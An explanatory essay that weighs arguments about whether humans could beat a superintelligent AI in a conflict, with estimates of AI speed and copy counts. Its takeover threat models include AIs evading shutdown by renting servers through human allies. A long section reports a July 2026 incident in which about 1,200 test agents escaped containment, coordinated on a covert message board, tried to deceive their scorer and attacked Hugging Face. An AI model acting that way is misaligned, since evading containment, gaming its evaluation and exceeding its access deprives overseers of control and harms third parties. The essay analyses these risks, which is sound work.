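# Could humans keep a decisive advantage over a superintelligent AI?

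## What would a decisive advantage be, and who thinks humans could keep one?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which examined what might happen if people built such a system and its goals conflicted with theirs. Part of the dispute since then has been about who would win a struggle between people and a superintelligence.

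Bostrom called the winning position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. A side with that lead can impose its will on all its opponents combined. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances, according to the entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination also requires more than the power to destroy, because the winner may need to be safe from every attack its opponents could make, now or later.

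An AI could do terrible harm without holding a decisive advantage. It might kill most people and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. People could also survive a hostile AI without dominating it, much as rival nuclear states survive each other. Humans own the factories, weapons and computers, but billions of owners act as one side only to the extent that they cooperate, and some of them might help the AI.

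Intelligence, power and the will to fight are different things, though this debate often conflates them. Intelligence is skill at cognitive tasks. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment". A brilliant prisoner has little of it. The will to fight depends on goals, and Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to certain addresses just because it becomes a better driver.

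Whether an AI would want a conflict is therefore a separate question, and from here on the question is only who would win. The answer assumes that a conflict happens, so it is not a forecast of doom or safety. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the writer Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026) that he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. That estimate covers the whole chain of events leading to extinction, including whether a conflict starts, so someone could share it and still expect people to lose any conflict that did start.

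### The case that people would lose

The argument has four premises:

1. The AI has large cognitive advantages over people.
2. Those advantages convert into power.
3. No asset on the human side offsets that power.
4. People cannot undo the result afterwards.

If all four hold, the AI prevails. Premises 2 and 3 are similar, but one can hold without the other. An AI might gain power by earning a fortune and winning many allies, and still have far less than the people who control the armies and the electricity. Premise 4 adds a condition about time, because a side can lose the first month of a conflict without losing for good.

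The best-known defenders of the whole argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the sixth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "We'd Lose". They press hardest on premise 3. In the book's online supplement, under the question *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, they answer that a machine need not have a weakness that evens the odds, just as humans had none when they met the dodo. In their view, a mind that can copy itself thousands of times, think ten thousand times faster than a person and learn more from fewer lessons has real advantages with no offsetting weakness. They allow that weaker armies sometimes beat stronger ones, but add that this happens much less often in life than in stories. This argument about base rates gives good reason not to count on a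 lucky flaw, but it takes the size of the AI's advantages as given.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He argued that systems no cleverer than skilled people could do this if enough copies ran at once (several hundred million, by his estimate). His argument therefore needs a weaker version of premise 1 than Yudkowsky and Soares's does.

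Karnofsky also considered the hope that many companies and governments will each have AI, so that nobody can overpower the rest. He replied that if the AIs coordinate with one another, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with those of humans. He assumed for the sake of the thought experiment that AI systems consistently join forces against people, which is a strong condition because it puts every AI in the world on the same side. If a good share of them kept working for their owners, the two sides' numbers and resources would be quite different.

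### Which premise each objector denies

Some critics reject premise 1. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, holds that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which an AI could be ahead, and "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept", as Russell quotes him. Russell answers that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension, which would satisfy even Kelly's standard.

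Others think the comparison makes sense but doubt that anyone will build a superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that nobody knows how to create such machines or even whether they are possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, is more optimistic about near-term progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, and that this will speed up experiments without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Both may be right, but their claims only make a contest between humans and a superintelligent AI less likely and wouldn't help humans if one happened.

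The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Three AI Pills* (2026) that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. That fits Newport and Lambert well but not Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay accepts that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor deny premise 2. They argue that capability becomes power only if people let it, and that people have many ways to prevent this, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each system only the access its task needs. They also weaken premise 1, since they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI.

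The essay leaves military AI out of its analysis, citing classified capabilities and dynamics specific to that field. This is a serious omission when the question is about a contest of power. The essay also lists controls that could keep a capable system from gaining power, but it doesn't show that people would win against a system that had already gained it.

In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September he wrote that people stay in control as long as AI development still has enough points where a human must step in. He thinks that could change if development became a closed loop with no such points. This view is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's than the slogan "normal technology" suggests.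 He disagrees with them about whether people will keep humans in the process, and about whether the controls would hold against a system much better than its keepers at finding ways around them.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes both premise 2 and premise 3 in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that humans owe their power mostly to knowledge they share and accumulate over generations, and only a little to individual brainpower. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. So an AI somewhat cleverer than any person would probably make some progress on such a project, but far less than a whole society could. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and people could refuse an AI all of them. Some tasks may leave little room to improve on human performance,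 though she guesses that there is a lot of room overall.

Grace's objections are strong against a single clever AI, but they weaken as AIs become more numerous and their lead over humans grows. She defines superhuman systems as "somewhat more capable than the most capable human", which is far short of superintelligence. She also grants that the total amount of machine thinking matters: AIs that add up to slightly more than one von Neumann probably can't take over the world, but AIs that add up to a million modern civilizations probably can. She concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

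Grace, like Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the AI's human opponents would have advanced AI tools of their own. An AI agent (a model that takes actions with tools over many steps) that produced art in late 2022 would have been far ahead of an artist in 2015, but not far ahead of an artist in 2022 who had an image generator. This seems right, but the tools help only if they keep working for people, and in Karnofsky's scenario they don't.

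How quickly the gap opens may matter as much as its size. In the comments on Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers discussed how much a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to improve to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, the figure under discussion, would leave the project with only a modest fraction of world output ($10 trillion), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another commenter objected that an AI could steal what it did not earn. Christiano thought it more likely that other parties would use force to confiscate the assets of a firm that had grown too dominant. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw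 little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The required rise in productivity also depends on the starting budget, so a project with a hundred times the budget would need a hundredth of the multiple.

Critics of premise 4 say people can always switch the machine off, which Russell thinks is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He replies that a superintelligent system would have foreseen this and taken steps to prevent it. Karnofsky says more specifically that AIs could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or keep operating in a company's own data center while appearing to do ordinary work. He concedes that the possibility of shutdown would make things harder for them. Russell's argument assumes that foreseeing a threat is enough to defeat it, but a system could foresee a shutdown and still be unable to prevent it.

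### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

There is no agreement that any existing system is superintelligent, though some people close to the field think superintelligence is near or already here. In July 2026, the month in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". A reply published by the University of Sydney called the incident a gross failure of security, not a sign of an emerging superintelligence, and argued that AI far exceeds people at some tasks but is hopeless at others that any child can do. The economist Noah Smith, in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (2026), cites an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. He concludes that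 general intelligence or superintelligence, whichever one calls it, "is certainly here", and is struck by how little daily life has changed. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered a post in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". The companies' own statements on self-improvement are more sober. Narayanan points out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart of its research work was still at zero in September, and quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

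Nobody has watched people contend with a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. The cleanest comes from board games, where programs already play far better than any human and researchers can test whether a flaw or a head start is enough to beat them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that games mislead, because they reward a kind of speed that most real tasks don't need. The AI incidents of 2026 happened in the real world but involved systems well short of superintelligence. History has examples of species, societies and institutions that met stronger ones, which bear directly on whether intelligence turns into power, although no earlier conqueror depended on the conquered to keep its mind running, as an AI would depend on people for electricity. Theory can put rough limits on how much speed, copying and better reasoning could add, though better reasoning is the hardest to quantify.

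## How much would speed and copying add?

Computer components are far faster than brain cells. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the clock rate of a modern processor at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times higher. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light. A human-like mind sped up by the full factor of ten million would get through a 40-year career in about two minutes.

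No existing system comes close to that, because a processor does much less in one cycle than a brain does in a two-hundredth of a second. A brain has tens of billions of neurons, all working at once. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion arithmetic operations to produce a single token, which is a word or piece of a word.

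### From fast chips to finished work

Output speed is easier to compare. Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. Commercial services often run large models at around 100 tokens a second, though this varies a lot between models and chips. At that rate, a model produces text about twelve times as fast as a person thinks.

But tokens per second is a poor guide to how fast a model gets work done, because it may need many more tokens than a person to finish the same job. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has a set of software tasks and knows how long each takes a skilled programmer. For every hour of the programmer's time, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that takes between 17 minutes and almost 3 hours. So a model that produces text twelve times faster than a person could finish the job three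 or four times faster than the programmer, or take almost three times as long. The 3-hour figure is probably too high, since some of those tokens may be ones the model read, and models read faster than they write. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so these figures may be out of date.

An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 compared the finished work of AI agents and human researchers more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem and shared their findings through a forum. In 800 hours of combined running time, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

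If all nine agents ran the whole time, they needed about 89 hours each, or just under four days. That was faster than the people, but the agents worked about ten times as many hours to close about four times as much of the gap. The last part of a gap is usually the hardest, so comparing progress per hour slightly understates the agents' performance. Even so, much of their lead seems to have come from their number and from working through the night. The extra hours were cheap, at about $22 each.

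METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model can complete with about a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview. People sometimes read this as a measure of speed, but the model might finish a 16-hour task in one hour or thirty. OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that its agents can do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days also describes the size of the tasks, not how fast the agents do them.

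Forecasts for future systems are much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, predicts superintelligent AIs that think at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that argues against building such systems, the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes "hundreds of times faster". Yudkowsky and Soares use ten thousand times human speed. The highest of these figures is 200 times the lowest, but for many projects the difference would hardly matter.

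### The part of a project that won't speed up

Suppose that a share s of a project can't go any faster, and that an AI does everything else k times as fast as people would. If people need one year, the AI still needs s years for the slow part, plus (1 − s)/k years for the rest. So:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Amdahl's law limits how much speed would add. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a job that they can share. If a fraction s of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can't go more than 1/s times as fast, however fast the AI is. With s = 10% and an AI that does the rest 10,000 times as fast as people, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, the speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.00009), or just under 10. With an AI only a hundred times as fast as people, it is 9.2.

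| Share that can't go faster | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |

AI has already sped up software development at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Research output must have grown by less than that, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though he says that some of his colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026). For comparison, if coding became eight times faster and nothing else changed, a researcher who used to spend 57% of the time coding would finish projects twice as fast. The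 new bottleneck at Anthropic is human code review, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

In a conflict, the benefit of speed would depend on how much physical waiting the plan involves. Breaking into computers involves almost none, while building weapons or power stations involves a lot, because cells take time to grow and concrete takes time to set. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. It also forecasts strong incentives to speed up the slow steps.

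The formula's main weakness as an argument for human safety is that it treats the plan as fixed. An AI that wanted to win quickly would look for plans with a small s. It could run trials in parallel or replace some of them with calculation. How far it could reduce s depends partly on how many experiments it needs, which depends on how well it reasons rather than how fast.

A tenfold speed-up would be a very large advantage. A side that did ten years of weapons development in one year would soon be fighting with equipment its opponents had barely begun to design. But people with their own AI tools would speed up too, and both sides would face the same physical delays. If most of a project is spent waiting for things like concrete to set, thinking faster gives a side little advantage over an opponent that already thinks fast enough to keep up with the physical work.

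### How many copies could run at once?

Amdahl's law also applies to copying, with the number of copies replacing k. A million copies can search a million files at once, but they can't do much to speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Faster thinking helps with both tasks, but neither speed nor copying shortens the time an AI spends waiting for outside events.

Each copy is one more running instance of the same stored weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Making another takes very little time, so the real limit is the supply of chips to run it on. Training a model needs an enormous amount of computing, and whoever trained it can use the same computers afterwards to run it. This is how Karnofsky arrived at his several hundred million copies:

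number of copies that can run for a year = computing used in training / computing that one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky gives his inputs in the footnotes to his Cold Takes post. He took them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training would take 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.15 × 10²¹ a year. The computation used for training could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky calculates that this is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

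Both inputs are judgment calls. Karnofsky set the compute needed to run the AI at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the training compute at ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. Using her central figure for either one lowers his estimate to about 32 million copies, and using both lowers it to about 3 million. He points out that the estimate rises instead under her central assumptions about how much compute training would require, though human-level AI would then arrive later.

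The models of 2025 give quite different inputs. The largest training runs that year used very roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. But the models also took much less computation to run. On Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, a copy that produces text at the speed of human thought uses between 0.8 trillion and 5 trillion operations a second, 20 to 120 times fewer than he assumed. With these inputs the formula gives between 3 million and 19 million copies. That is 17 to 100 times fewer than his inputs give, but still a larger workforce than any company has.

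Epoch AI started from the computers OpenAI uses to serve its customers and estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinking for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would equal 80 million workers if its tokens were worth as much as a person's. But GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's work on METR's software tasks, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and settled on 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, which is Karnofsky's figure. Dividing the same computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses gives only about 100,000 workers, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a worker.

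*Counting AGIs*, an essay that collects such estimates, includes two earlier guesses. Tom Davidson, a researcher who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, expected that 3 million copies of GPT-5 could run in parallel, and ten times as many of its successor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought there would be perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI could do everything a person can, and that they would soon work at more than ten times human speed. All these methods are rough, so millions to hundreds of millions seems the right range for a large AI company this decade.

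Speed and copying draw on the same supply of chips, so they aren't two separate multipliers. The *Compute Forecast* projects about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed. That is about as much thinking per second as 50 million copies at human speed, and it would need roughly the same amount of computing, although running each copy faster usually wastes some. In a conflict, an AI could run a few very fast planners or many slow workers, but it couldn't maximize speed and number at the same time.

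All these figures count workers only on tasks that the models can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Seven million AI workers that can't do all of anyone's job are worth less than seven million people, though it is hard to say how much less. A superintelligence would, by definition, not have this limitation.

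### Are there enough chips?

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that chips running copies of an AI can't do anything else at the same time. Its authors guess that an AI company spends about 60% of its computing on customers, 30% on training its next model and 10% on experiments. They think a shortage of computing for experiments holds research back, so every chip that runs a digital researcher slows research down. They conclude that "it makes sense to run zero copies" unless the digital researchers have better ideas than the best human researchers.

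This is a good objection to the idea that copies would quickly build a much better AI. It is weaker in a conflict, because copies that break into computers, persuade people or earn money need few chips beyond the ones they run on. Even in AI research, running the copies may take only a small share of the computing. The *Compute Forecast* puts them at only 6% of a company's total, and experiments at 35%. A superintelligence would also meet the magazine's condition about better ideas.

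An AI could also try to get more chips. Karnofsky expects that copies would earn money and use it to rent computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they already had. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing lies outside the top companies, so there would be plenty to rent. But the AI could use these computers only if their owners agreed to the deal, failed to notice that the customer was an AI, or lost control of their machines.

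Growth by ordinary means has been fast but not instant. OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI also found that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity for running agents also grew 4.6-fold, its 7 million workers would have become about 32 million.

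Epoch AI estimated that each H100 could run about fifteen digital workers in 2025, so Karnofsky's 300 million would need the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Running 300 million digital workers therefore wouldn't require exotic hardware.

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hard part is getting a computer to solve a problem at all, and that solving it quickly and at high volume comes soon after. The growth figures support this if "soon" means a few years. For it to mean a few weeks, the AI would have to take over other people's chips or find ways to make its software need much less computing power.

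### What about 1,200 agents did in July 2026

Another objection to Karnofsky is that a workforce of that size would be very hard to organise. A company that suddenly had a hundred million new employees would struggle to find jobs for them, let alone stop them from repeating one another's work. The usual reply is that copies could manage other copies. This was mostly speculation until July 2026, when a large group of agents organised itself without permission.

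OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran each agent in a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system that supplied software packages. They went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, apparently to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

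The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators had to rely on AI tools to read most of the transcripts, so some of their finer counts are approximate. The dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, except where noted in the table.

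| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet and start the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access (Wijk and colleagues) |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about other activity by agents |
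| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models chiefly responsible |

The agents organised quickly. More than 50 found the board within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed conventions for claiming work and telling others to stop. Of the 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, which probably helped.

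Some agents even sacrificed their own chances by letting others recruit them for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the rest of the group useful information. Human organisations have trouble getting people to make such sacrifices. Partly because of them, the group reached some milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably have missed on its own.

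The agents' coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and some of the cooperation broke down into conflict. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. Still, the objection about organisation looks weaker than it did, at least for groups of about a thousand. It could still hold for hundreds of millions, since the number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of workers.

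In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to the company's September figures, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Karnofsky's estimate is about 10,000 times larger. An automatic monitor checked each action the agents took and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents worked under human direction, presumably on many separate jobs, so this is evidence that a company can use tens of thousands of copies, but not that the copies could act together as one force.

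The incident is more worrying on speed. OpenAI began to contain the attack nine days after it started, and most of the delay was human. On 27 June, a security tool had already raised an alert about agents using the package system as a message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July, then resumed the tests two days later, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood what the message board meant. Physical processes slow almost no part of an intrusion, so s was close to zero for the attackers, while the defenders had to wait for people to notice, discuss and decide.

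The agents were not trying to beat people, though. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that tampered with their own records were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not a human reader. Hugging Face shut them out within about two days of the break-in, and OpenAI was later able to switch the models off. With a superintelligence that expected such a response, the same nine days could be much more damaging, depending on whether people could still cut off its machines at the end.

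### The same mistake in every copy

Copying is valuable in large part because a new copy starts with everything the model learned in training, including its skills and whatever goals it has, while a new human worker needs about twenty years of upbringing and education. Aguirre expects that superintelligent systems could form groups "much larger and more effective" than groups of people. Identical training would probably help, because the members would understand one another's methods from the start. But when one copy learns something on the job, the others don't get it automatically. Somebody has to send it to them or train it into the next version.

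Copies with the same kind of goal won't necessarily cooperate either. If each copy's goal is to finish its own task, their goals differ. In July, many of the agents had impossible tasks and the same kind of scorer, so their interests largely coincided, which may explain some of their teamwork.

Copies with identical training tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy misjudges an opponent, consulting a million others may not help, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on many others. The copies could reduce this risk by taking on different roles, starting from different information or using several different models, but the more they differed, the harder it would be to keep them working together. Unlike people, though, all copies that use the same weights could be fixed with a single correction to those weights.

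The July incident included a mistake of this kind. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. They didn't use them because they assumed the scorer would also read their records to check that they had found the answers in the intended way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the supposed check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

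It isn't clear how much of this was due to identical training. The agents got the idea from a published paper about the test, and newcomers then picked it up from the message board. People who read the same paper and talked only to one another might have made the same mistake. But the more than a thousand agents did not make a thousand independent judgments, and estimates that count each copy as a separate worker don't account for this.

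## How much could better reasoning achieve with little evidence?

Much of the delay in research comes from waiting for experiments, so an AI that needed fewer experiments could gain more than one that only thought faster. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that includes an argument, makes the boldest claim about how few it would need.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and each change gives people one bit (a single either-or signal). After about a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, the flickering stops, and the next batch comes ten years later. Scientists have no other evidence, but with ten years to study each batch, they work out that each one is a frame of a film from a world with different physics. Over an immense stretch of time, they learn the senders' psychology and science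 and get onto their internet. Finally they trick one of the senders into mixing vials that came in the mail, which produces the first in a series of tiny machines. For the senders, only three days have passed since they began talking to Earth. The people on Earth represent a superintelligence, and the senders represent humanity.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would have thought of general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

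Yudkowsky accepts that, in theory, one bit of evidence can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. So n bits can at best pick out one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, which for 20 bits is one in about a million. By that standard a single webcam picture, with millions of bits, is a huge amount of evidence, though real pictures contain much less information than their bit count because most pixels repeat their neighbours. Yudkowsky also says that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

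That last condition is a serious problem for the apple example. At the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton are around one part in a billion, so a webcam that could locate the apple to within a thousandth of the picture would be about a million times too coarse to detect them. A computational physicist argued in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that Yudkowsky's passage is wrong or at least misleading. Newton's law is also far simpler to write down, so a reasoner that favours simple theories would have no reason to prefer Einstein's after seeing the apple. Yudkowsky only claimed that relativity would be on the list of candidates, which is easier to defend. But a huge number of theories would fit three frames, so having the right one among them wouldn't be much help to an AI trying to build something.

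Sometimes very slight evidence does contain the answer. Security researchers recovered an encryption key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers connected to the same USB hub. The phone's power use varied slightly as it calculated with the key, which caused a flicker in the light too faint and fast for a person to notice. Unlike the apple, the light had a measurable correlation with what the observer wanted to know, and intelligence can help find such correlations but can't create them.

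### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more careful case in the online supplement to their book, under the question *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They accept that slow experiments can hold back even very fast thinkers, but they think better reasoning can replace many experiments and speed up others. An AI might find the answer in old observations, or run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable test. It might combine several experiments and work out which results came from which. If it still had ten plausible theories, it could build a device that would work whichever one was true.

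One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This shows that people can reduce a bottleneck by working on it. Still, the project took 13 years, and the better methods also needed experiments.

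Their other main example is Einstein. Astronomers tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, when they measured how far the sun bent starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't. In 1911, however, Einstein had predicted only half the correct amount of bending, and he fixed the mistake when he completed the theory in 1915. A superintelligence would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would catch fewer of them if it ran fewer tests. Einstein also needed little new evidence because other people had carefully measured Mercury's orbit for generations.

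Kevin Kelly, who doubts that intelligence has a single scale, also doubts that it can do so much alone. He calls the belief that it can "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues against a scenario much like the end of Yudkowsky's story, in which an AI emails orders to laboratories and has advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly says nobody, however clever, could discover how cells age from the existing literature, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Experiments on cells and animals take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. A simulation can run faster than a cell, but someone has to check it against real cells.

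Kelly's conclusion that "you can relax" doesn't follow if the worry is a conflict with an AI. Two of his examples, curing ageing and building a fusion reactor, are among the hardest problems in science, and people chose them because they want the answers. An AI that wanted to win a conflict could choose a problem that needed less new knowledge. Kelly also expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, so he is mainly arguing that the results won't be instant.

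Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a middle position. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and what gets in the way once intelligence is plentiful. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could play the part of the planes:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
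- missing data, as in particle physics
- complexity that makes a system unpredictable
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

Laws and customs would slow a hostile AI much less than a law-abiding one, as Amodei acknowledges. An AI that ignored the rules for clinical trials could run some experiments sooner. It would still need laboratories, and people who knew what it was doing could refuse to work for it.

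Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing tests on cells that replace tests on animals. He guesses that the most important discoveries in biology, often new tools, could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. CRISPR is a good example of an answer that people could have found earlier, but it was chosen in hindsight, and biologists of the 1980s knew of many other curiosities that led nowhere. Even if Amodei is right, most projects would still involve months of waiting after a tenfold speed-up.

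### Why better measurement buys so little in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error d, then after a time t the error is about

d × e^(Lt)

where L is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives

useful time = (1/L) × ln(tolerance/d)

The useful time grows only logarithmically with measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount, ln(10)/L, or about 2.3/L.

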